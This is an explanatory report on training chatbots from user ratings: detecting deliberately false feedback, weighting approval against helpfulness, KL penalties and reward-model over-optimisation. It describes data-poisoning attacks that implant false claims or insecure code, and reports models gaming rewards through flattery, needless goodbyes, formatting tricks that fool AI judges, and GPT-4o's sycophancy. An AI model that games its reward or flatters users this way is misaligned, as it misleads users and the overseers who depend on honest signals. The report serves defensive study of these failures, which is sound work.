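Logs from a live product rarely show what caused a change, because the system, its users and the people who leave ratings all change at once. In *Who's in Charge?*, the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise coincided roughly with the release of new models, but users may also have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, people may also have left fewer ratings about them, which would make personal conversations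 a larger share of those rated.

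## Guarding against deliberately false feedback

Most feedback is sincere, even when users praise a harmful reply or reward flattery. But some people knowingly give false ratings to change what a system does.

Spammers have an obvious motive to give false feedback, because clicking "not spam" strongly signals to a mail filter that it made a mistake and shouldn't block similar messages, as Microsoft's *A bit more on the spam chief interview* explains. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of these votes at a large web mail provider and found bots using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on spam. Their detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large campaigns of false "not spam" reports against Gmail between late November 2017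 and early 2018, but gives no figure for how much they changed the filter.

Other people want to promote something or damage a rival. In 2017, according to Bursztein, a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the app store rankings. Companies also try to influence chatbots, though the known cases don't involve ratings. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide sellers spammed a Reddit forum to do this. Microsoft found 31 companies trying to plant recommendations of themselves in AI assistants' memories. Others just enjoy sabotage. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers devoted to feeding falsehoods to AI systems.

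### What Tay and BlenderBot learned

In March 2016, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay sent over 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, some of them openly Nazi, before Microsoft took it offline.

At least some of the chatbot Tay's racist tweets only repeated what users told it to say, although people often describe Tay as having learned racism from them. Walker (2016) explains in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* that anyone could write "repeat after me" and Tay would send back whatever words followed. This fault in the product would have caused those tweets even if Tay had learned nothing.

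It's less clear whether Tay also learned from these exchanges. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, as Public Radio Tulsa (2016) reported. According to a case study on PromptRiskDB, the repeated phrases skewed Tay's data, and it then used offensive language unprompted. But Microsoft had built Tay from public data, which may have already contained such language, so an unprompted insult doesn't prove that Tay learned it that day. Proving that would require comparing the model before and after the attack.

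The evidence is much better for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released to American adults in August 2022. Meta trained the next version later, on saved conversations, so trolls could provoke the chatbot but couldn't change it while they talked. Xu, Ju and colleagues analysed about 228,000 of these conversations in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 26% of the conversations met that definition.

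A user who is rude to a chatbot can still rate it honestly. The table shows how many of BlenderBot's replies were judged good by paid annotators, grouped by how users had reacted.

| User's reaction | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No feedback | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Marked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Marked as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

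In adversarial conversations, likes and reports of inappropriate replies were less reliable than in other conversations, while off-topic complaints were slightly more reliable. All three still helped separate good replies from bad ones. A team that discarded all ratings from abusive users would therefore lose a lot of honest feedback.

Removing users whose ratings looked suspicious raised the accuracy of Meta's reward model from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training it on annotators' labels instead gave 88.8%, and using both gave 89.2%. Annotators also labelled the test data, so the comparison favours the models trained on their labels.

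When the researchers trained a small version of BlenderBot to imitate users' messages, the share of its replies that the reward model scored as good fell from 82.9% to 79.0%. Training it on its own past replies, with the reward model's score for each, raised the share to 90.4%. The full-size model trained on the log, BlenderBot 3x, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the original. BlenderBot therefore learned from its users mainly through filtered judgements of its replies rather than by imitating what they wrote.

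### Can one account implant a false claim?

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that ratings from one ordinary account can make a small model accept a false claim. They simulated such an account, mixed its ratings with genuine ones from a public dataset, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them, mainly using KTO. They tested the model with two-option questions, where random guessing would pick the false answer half the time.

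| Topic | False ratings in the training data | False answers before | False answers after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An invented animal | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 34% | 81% |
| False financial news | 100 alongside 10,000 genuine ones (1%) | 34% | 73% |

The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. It didn't repeat the claims about the animal or the news even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were false. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were false, it repeated the false claim in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to implant. With only 200 false ratings, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended coding tasks, perhaps because it could already write such code and the ratings only had to make it do so more often.

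The training method may matter too. Hillel and colleagues describe the results with DPO as comparable, but their reported figures are much lower, at 11% for two-option questions and 5% for free answers.

The most worrying finding for large systems is that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of false ratings, not on their share. If this holds at any scale, millions of honest ratings about other subjects won't protect a model. But the largest mixture had only about 10,000 ratings, and 100 false ratings in a million would be a hundred times more diluted. Hillel and colleagues also couldn't test the safeguards in commercial products, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that misleading this kind of training may take a large set of false preferences. The experiments don't show that one person could corrupt a leading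 chatbot, but they are a good reason not to rely on dilution alone.

### Limits per account

The simplest defence is to limit how much each account can contribute. Bursztein suggests either a fixed maximum or weights that shrink as an account sends more reports. Without a limit, if 1,000 users of the recipe assistant give two ratings each and one prolific rater gives 500, that rater supplies a fifth of all ratings.

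| Rule | Prolific rater's total weight | Everyone else's | Prolific rater's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 500 | 2,000 | 20% |
| At most ten ratings per account | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| An account's nth rating counts as 1/n | 6.8 | 1,500 | 0.5% |

The rater may still account for a large share of the ratings on a small subject. If all 500 of the rater's ratings are about home canning, and other users gave only 20 on that subject, the limit of ten reduces the rater's share from 96% to 33%. A team should therefore check shares by subject as well as overall.

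People can also get around a limit by using more accounts. With 50 accounts, the rater could again submit 500 ratings. Bursztein notes that such limits have helped create a black market in accounts. A team can also limit each internet address, but then everyone in a hospital or university that uses a single address would share one allowance.

The limit also excludes good feedback, such as 490 of the ratings from a dietitian who has carefully corrected 500 recipes. A team can reduce this loss by keeping the excess ratings and having someone review a sample of them.

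### Agreement across independent users

Another defence is to act on a judgement only when several independent people share it. Counting votes isn't enough, since one organised group can cast many. Community Notes, the system in which users of X write and rate corrections to misleading posts, instead looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe its core formula:

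predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system estimates all these quantities from past ratings. If only people with similar viewpoints like a note, the last term accounts for most of their support and the note's quality score stays low. X displays a note only if that score passes a threshold, typically 0.40.

But the system infers people's viewpoints from their ratings, so a coordinated group can make its accounts look more diverse than they are. In simulations on X's data, adding fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The simulations left out X's other safeguards, which include looking for accounts that rate suspiciously alike and recalculating scores without the most active 0.1% of raters.

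X has since added a check that uses only ratings it requested from contributors. If a note's score from these ratings differs too much from its overall score, X doesn't display the note. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if a system asks a random 1% of raters, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts.

Requiring agreement is slow. In January 2025, 88.1% of the 1.85 million notes still needed more ratings, although many of those may not have been worth showing. Requiring agreement is also harder with a chatbot, because usually only one person sees each reply. A team would have to group replies that make the same claim and look for agreement about that claim.

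Requiring agreement can also exclude feedback from people who know something that others don't. Suppose the assistant calls a recipe gluten-free although it contains ordinary soy sauce, which is made with wheat. The 5% of users with coeliac disease report the error, and the other 95% like the recipe. A system that requires broad agreement would ignore those reports. It's safer to require agreement before the system learns a new claim, but to let a single credible report trigger a check.

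### Trust scores

A trust score estimates how reliable each rater is from all of their ratings. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, developed several versions. The one that did best in most of their tests works like this:

1. Divide the ratings into several parts.
2. Predict the ratings in each part with a model trained on the other parts.
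3. Remove every rating from users who disagree with the predictions too often.
4. Remove individual ratings that disagree with the predictions from the users who remain.
5. Train the final model on the rest.

The researchers tested this on a classifier that learned to recognise unsafe messages from 200 examples. Half of the simulated users were trolls. The table shows how often the classifier was wrong.

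| What the trolls did | No filter | Trust scores | All troll data removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed 80% of their labels | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Did the same with harder messages | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Labelled everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Labelled many messages at random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Sent only subtle unsafe messages, labelled safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

In the last row, trust scores made the classifier worse. The data contained no correctly labelled messages of that difficult kind, so the model had no good standard for judging the trolls.

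The method also discards honest data. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5%. Against trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, only 54% of the examples it removed were ones it was meant to catch.

Ju and colleagues also tried a version of the method on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3. Considering a user's other messages helped to identify poor ones, but the experiment did not test whether the method could recognise dishonest ratings.

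Trust scores penalize experts because they count disagreement as a sign of bad faith. If a food safety specialist gives a thumbs-down to 40 of 50 canning recipes that everyone else likes, the specialist disagrees with the crowd 80% of the time, much like one of the trolls in the table. Sincere people also disagree often. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that paid annotators disagreed with 30% of users' likes and 21% of their dislikes. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judgements vary with culture and expertise, and some questions have no single correct answer.

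A similar problem occurs when participants send updates, rather than ratings, to a shared model. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026), one method suppressed two malicious participants but also cut an honest participant's weight to almost zero for most of training.

### Dictated replies, delays and reference questions

A thumbs-up on a reply that the user dictated is weak evidence of how well the model answers questions. Excluding every reply that closely follows the user's text from training would have kept Tay's "repeat after me" exchanges out of its data, but it would also remove most feedback on tasks where people often have good reasons to supply the words, such as proofreading a letter, translating a menu or turning a recipe into a table. It's better to exclude only the ratings that would teach the model a factual claim the user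 provided.

Waiting before training gives a team time to notice a sudden wave of similar ratings and to close fake accounts. Before anyone relies on a new version, the team can also compare its decisions with the old version's on the same traffic, as Bursztein recommends. A delay doesn't stop an attacker who spreads false ratings over several months, and it also delays honest feedback. A week's wait would make Cursor's five-hour updates impossible and cause a spam filter to miss a week of new spam.

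Finally, a team can keep a set of trusted reference questions and release a new version only if it answers them correctly. Bursztein recommends this for spam filters, with a mix of known attacks and normal messages. The questions have to cover the claims someone might want to change. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed while the model learned to choose false answers about the invented animal.

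Reference questions can also test raters. When Ju and colleagues hired people to label messages, they included one conversation with a known answer and discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong. A product could occasionally ask frequent raters about a reply whose quality the team already knows. The food safety specialist could then earn trust without agreeing with the crowd, provided the reference answers are right. If they contain an outdated canning time, the specialist fails the test, and the team rejects any new version that has learned the correct time.

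## Deciding how strongly feedback should influence training

After removing false ratings, a team still has to decide how much influence the honest ones should have. It can limit that influence by giving approval a small weight relative to other rewards, penalising departures from a reference model, or rejecting replies below a minimum standard. It can also stop training early, or use feedback only to select examples.

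### Weighing approval against helpfulness

Suppose the recipe assistant writes two replies to a request, and two reward models score them from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for predicted approval. The team adds up the scores like this:

total = 0.7 × helpfulness + w × approval

| | Helpfulness | Approval | Total if w = 0.1 | Total if w = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.590 | 0.650 |
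| Reply B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.515 | 0.705 |

Reply A scores higher when the weight on approval, w, is 0.1, and reply B scores higher when w is 0.3. A's lead in helpfulness is worth 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14 points, and B's lead in approval is worth 0.65w, so the two tie when w is about 0.22. Near that point, a small change in w can reverse which reply training encourages.

The right weight also depends on how widely the scores vary. If the gap in approval were half as large, the switch would come at a weight of 0.43 instead of 0.22. A team therefore can't copy a weight from another company without knowing how that company scaled its scores.

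### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues tested three feedback weights with users of Meta's chatbot. They had chosen hearts as the feedback signal partly because hearts were linked to second-week use, after accounting for first-day use. Thumbs-up had a weaker link, and thumbs-down had a negative one.

The team then tested whether its reward model, the classifier that predicts hearts, could forecast users' reactions in the live product. It used the classifier to score replies from ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the average scores with the change in hearts when users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95, so the classifier can help identify a version that users will like less before the team releases it. But none of the ten versions had been trained on hearts. Training on a classifier's scores favours replies that it overrates, so its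 forecasts may be less accurate for a model trained that way.

For the main experiment, the team trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, but the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each copy repeatedly wrote four replies to a prompt and trained on the best one, with a KL penalty to limit how much it changed. Each copy then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

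| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in hearts from users | — | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a drop of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the original model's reply about 56% of the time, and a drop of 0.07 means about 52%.

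The needless goodbyes probably explain little of the increase in hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. If that ratio held in the live test, the extra goodbyes would have raised the number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase probably came from a more cheerful tone, since hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The experiment doesn't show whether people benefited from that tone.

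The smaller weight of 0.1 protected helpfulness, and the researchers saw no obvious reward hacking. But that version had almost three times as many goodbyes as the original, and its safety violations rose as much as they did at 0.3. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

One reason may be that the team gave each reward its own prompts. The helpfulness model scored replies to general instructions, the safety model those to adversarial prompts, and the heart classifier those to prompts from the product. The weights therefore balanced three training tasks rather than three scores for the same reply as in the recipe example. The model may have received little penalty for a needless goodbye to a product user, because the helpfulness model didn't score that reply.

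### Minimum standards

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the reply also has a high helpfulness score. In the recipe example, a minimum helpfulness score of 0.75 rules out reply B, so reply A wins at any approval weight.

A minimum doesn't protect quality above the threshold. Suppose a third reply scores 0.76 for helpfulness and 0.99 for approval. It passes the 0.75 minimum and beats A even at an approval weight of 0.1. Training can therefore push helpfulness down towards 0.75, so the team should set the minimum at a level it would accept for most replies, not just the worst ones.

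The team must also decide whether the minimum applies to every reply or to the average. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general approach as maximising one main reward while keeping the others above set thresholds. If the threshold is an average of 0.75, a model can pass by scoring 0.95 on half its replies and 0.55 on the other half. An average may be acceptable for friendliness, but the safety of cooking advice needs a minimum on every reply.

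Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, describe a softer version that the Chinese platform RedNote uses for AI answers to searches. They divide their scores into basic requirements, such as factual accuracy and correct format, and desirable qualities, such as a concise answer. Instead of adding the two groups together, they multiply them:

reward = B × U

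U is the weighted average of the desirable qualities. B is the geometric mean of the basic scores, with each score s first converted to (s + 0.01) / 1.01 so that a single zero doesn't reduce the whole reward to zero.

This gate gets weaker as a team adds requirements. If a reply completely fails one of two requirements, B is about 0.10, so the reply loses about 90% of its reward. If it completely fails one of six, B is about 0.46, and it loses only about 54%. A well-written answer with an invented fact could then get a higher reward than a dull but accurate one. If a team can't tolerate a certain failure, it should use a separate gate for that failure or reject any reply that has it.

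Wu and colleagues compared the gate with a weighted sum of the same scores. The gate raised the average score for avoiding hallucinations from 0.971 to 0.984 and the usability score from 0.860 to 0.910, while basic answer quality fell from 0.991 to 0.988. These scores came from the same system that provided the reward, but human experts who compared answers to 1,000 searches also favoured the gated model over the alternatives they saw. In a live test, a measure of how often people read the answer rose by 1.03%, and repeat searches fell by 2.81%. That test compared the new model with the one from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it how much the gate contributed.

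### Why quality rises and then falls

Over-optimisation happens when training keeps improving a proxy after the true quality has started to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this carefully. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of replies, then optimised a language model's replies against the smaller models' scores.

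True quality rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. The researchers measured how far the replies had moved from the original model's using d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n selection, the gain in true quality was approximately

gain = d × (α − β × d)

and for reinforcement learning it was approximately

gain = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes how much quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. (This β isn't the strength of the KL penalty.) For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows what happens if α is 1 and β is 0.25, which are invented values.

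| Replies to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain is largest at d = α / 2β, which is 2 here. Choosing from 60,000 replies is hardly better than choosing from four. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 replies per prompt, then confirmed that it also worked for 60,000.

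Quality falls when the reward model's errors grow as replies become more unusual. For example, if longer recipes were better in its training data, the reward model may keep raising its score for longer recipes, even when they run to ten pages. Random errors don't usually cause the fall. If a score is the true quality plus random noise, a high-scoring reply is partly just lucky, so the gain is real but smaller than the score suggests.

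The fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same amount to every score. The ranking is still right, so choosing the highest-scoring reply does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour particular kinds of reply, as the heart classifier's errors favoured goodbyes.

#### Newer evidence

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when an AI judge scored answers against a list of criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it every 20 steps on different medical questions. The judge that provided the training reward and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much both scored each test. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score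 climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

The stronger judge can be wrong too, but a constant bias wouldn't make its score fall while the other score rose. The researchers also found that the trained model's answers had become more alike and more formulaic.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that DPO and similar methods, which skip the reward model, also make a model worse if they move it too far from where it started.

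More data helps, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. If K is the smaller, the model has room to move further. If log M is the smaller, moving further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the team can allow about twice the KL divergence, but the best gain rises by only about 41%.

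The researchers tested how the gain depends on M using up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. In the main test, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gains, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for the square root of M. Returns clearly diminish as M grows, but the exact formula is less certain.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the difference between what people choose and what they want. This difference matters a lot for user feedback, because even a classifier that predicted every heart perfectly would reward a pleasant goodbye that the user didn't need, and more hearts in the training data wouldn't change that.

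### The KL penalty

The KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, is the term β × KL in the usual training goal, average reward − β × KL. Here

KL = average of log(π(reply) / π_ref(reply))

As in DPO, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give to a reply. The average is over replies from the model in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that many systems calculate the penalty for each token by comparing the logarithms of the two probabilities. The reward usually comes only at the end of the reply.

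If training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, each reply's probability is proportional to

π_ref(reply) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the reference model needlessly ends 1% of conversations, and the reward model scores the replies that do so one point higher than all others. The table shows how common those replies become.

| β | Needless goodbyes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7% |
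| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 makes a small difference, while halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 removes nearly all the normal replies. A team should therefore try several values, because a slightly weaker penalty can cause much more drift. The right β also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a team that doubles all its rewards has to double β to keep the same balance.

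#### When the penalty helps

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small models on school maths problems with two kinds of reward. One was a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format. The other was a score from an AI judge. The judge had the correct answer, but the models could still fool it, for instance with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The table shows the share of test problems each model actually got right.

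| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| AI judge, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Fixed rule, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Fixed rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

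The KL penalty prevented a collapse in the first row but limited useful learning in the last. Some developers have stopped using it for tasks with rule-based rewards. A reward model trained on user feedback is more like the AI judge than the fixed rule, so a team using one has more reason to keep the penalty.

The researchers' alternative, gradient regularisation, steers training towards models whose reward hardly changes when their weights change slightly. The idea is that tricks often depend on narrow details, such as a bracket in the right place, while a good answer stays good if the wording changes slightly. This method did best in all four rows. But the researchers warn that it could favour exploiting a broad mistake in the reward model, such as giving high scores to every kind of flattery.

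#### What a small KL can hide

The penalty limits the average change in the model's replies, good or bad. Suppose 2% of users want encouragement for harmful plans, and the model goes from giving it in 1% of its replies to these users to 50%. The KL divergence for those users is about 1.6, but if nothing changes for anyone else, the average over all users is only 0.03.

A model's replies need testing even when the KL divergence is low. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that when a model was trained on legal reasoning, its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the reward rose and the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that the original had got right, and got only four right that the original had got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

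The choice of reference model matters too. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current model at regular intervals. For a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, this raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62% to 78%. But each replacement lets the model move further from where it started, so a team that does this should keep comparing new versions with the original model.

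### Stopping early

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping reinforcement learning earlier. Stopping early is simpler because it needs no new term in the reward, but the team has to know when to stop.

The reward can't show this because it keeps rising. Yang and colleagues' second judge could have shown it, because its score peaked around step 240. A team can do the same by training with a cheap reward model and paying for a better judge or human reviewers only at regular checkpoints.

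*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) proposes stopping training after k declines in a row on an outside test and keeping the version with the best score. For example, if k is 3 and the scores are 28, 30, 31, 30.5, 30 and 29, training stops at 29 and the team keeps the version that scored 31.

The value of k is a compromise between wasted training and false alarms. If true quality isn't changing and the scores vary only by chance, three scores in a row have a one-in-six chance of showing two consecutive declines, and four in a row have a one-in-24 chance of showing three. False alarms become more likely over a long training run, so the outside test should have enough questions to keep the noise small.

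In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, simpler rules that ended training at a fixed point or when the training loss levelled off either stopped 65% of the healthy runs or missed over half of the runs with reward hacking. The simulation doesn't show how well their own rule would work on real training.

Yang and colleagues also tried to delay the decline. They left out a random 30% to 50% of the judge's criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same ones. On science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training rose from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. The peak scores differed less, at 67.5% without the change and 69.8% with it. A team that stops training near the peak would therefore gain much less from this method than one that trains for too long.

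### Meta's AI characters

Nie and colleagues had to make these choices repeatedly across 15 versions of Meta's AI characters. They tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight afterwards. Each release had a seven-day A/B test with two main measures, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active. Because depth can rise simply when less active users leave, the two measures need to be read together.

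Most releases did well. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Version 12 was the failure described earlier. Its reward-model win rate over the previous version reached 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal prompts, and depth fell by 2.9%. The team now watches for such disagreement and keeps the win rate on user traffic below 65%. The next three versions followed these rules and did better.

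One failure among eight releases is little evidence that 65% is the right limit, even for Meta. The limit also applies to the change in each release, not to the total change across releases. In a series of eight versions where each new one wins 60% of comparisons with the one before, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the last would beat the first about 94% of the time. A team should therefore also compare new versions with a much older one.

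Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. Since version 11 was one of the most successful, the team couldn't have identified the failure from this change alone. It reduced emoji use in later versions by changing its annotation guidelines and training data. Correcting the reward model wasn't enough. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, yet the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the team began cleaning up the prompts too.

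#### Using reactions only to select examples

The biases described earlier in Nie and colleagues' models of user reactions have four different causes.

| What happens in conversations | What the model learns |
| --- | --- |
| Users skip early questions and rate the final answer | To score long answers above clarifying questions |
| Users give a thumbs-up as they say goodbye | To favour flattery and farewells |
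| Some activities attract a higher share of positive reactions | To recognise the activity instead of judging the reply |
| Users are already pleased or annoyed before the latest reply | To score the earlier mood |

The last two biases mostly cancel out when an algorithm compares replies to the same prompt, because those replies share the activity and the earlier conversation. The first two don't, so reinforcement learning could keep increasing the reward by making answers longer or more flattering. The team therefore uses these models only in rejection sampling.

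Rejection sampling limits the effect of the biases but doesn't remove them. Existing models write the candidate replies, and the main reward model, trained on annotators' choices, also affects which one is chosen. Repeating the selection many times weakens this protection. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four replies, but for about 10,000 steps, with the heart classifier scoring the replies to its own set of prompts. Their chatbot still learned needless goodbyes. A team that uses feedback only for selection should therefore limit the number of rounds and keep another score in the ranking.

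#### What engagement leaves out

Nie and colleagues say their goal was to increase engagement, which their A/B tests measured. They also tracked safety, unnecessary refusals and how well characters followed instructions. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But they didn't measure whether people benefited from the conversations. If someone spends an extra hour with a character each evening, engagement depth rises whether that person feels less lonely or has stopped calling friends.

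The chatbot's other abilities also declined. By version 7, it scored 50.5% on a difficult maths test, compared with 68.0% for the standard Llama model of the same size, and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 86.0%. These losses may be acceptable for a fictional character, but a team building a general assistant would probably want to set a minimum standard for such skills.

### Choosing a setting

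A team can combine these controls in the following order.

1. **Set the limits before training.** Choose minimum scores for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, and decide how much of a decline is acceptable. Include behaviour that the feedback might encourage, such as flattery, needless goodbyes or fewer questions.
2. **Start without user feedback.** Train one version with an approval weight of 0, so that the team can tell which changes come from the feedback.
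3. **Try several weights.** Keep everything else the same and increase the approval weight in small steps. Begin with a KL penalty, then try a stronger and a weaker one at the most promising weight.
4. **Use an outside judge at regular checkpoints.** Stop when its score has fallen several times in a row, and keep the best version from each run.
5. **Reject versions that break a limit.** Check important groups and topics separately, and read the replies whose scores rose most.
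6. **Test the smallest weight that brings a worthwhile gain.** Compare it on live users with the version that has a weight of 0. If no weight passes, use the feedback only to select examples, or leave it out of training.
7. **Repeat the checks after each release.** Retrain the reward model on reactions to the new version, and keep an old version for comparison.

The live test is necessary because higher reward scores don't always lead to better results with users. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that one method improved some of a recommender's reward scores but had no significant effect on its main engagement measures.

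Averages can also hide losses for some users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest penalised recommendations that people opened and quickly left. Overall results on its home page improved, but less active users later became less engaged and less likely to return. Pinterest then changed the threshold for a quick exit to one second for core users and half a second for everyone else.

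The procedure's result for Meta's three chatbots depends on the limits the team sets. If the team allows the helpfulness score to fall by up to 0.1, the version with a weight of 0.1 passes and the one with 0.3 fails. If safety violations must also stay below 12%, both fail, and the team should keep the version with a weight of 0 until it can train a safer one.

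## Testing an update before and after release

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, on a small number of users, who liked it. The company then released the update to everyone, but withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company usually tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one model. This time, the changes included fresher data and better use of feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of its users. The update also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

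Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so it probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a general effect. Thumbs data was one of several suspected causes, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates them.

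Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm when combined. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one. A new feedback reward gives the flattering reply 0.6 points more than the honest one, and another change gives it 0.5 more. The honest reply still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply scores 0.1 points higher. A team should therefore repeat all its checks on the combined version. If that version fails, the team can look for the cause by training versions that each leave out one change.

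Before the launch, OpenAI had this evidence:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers who chatted with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

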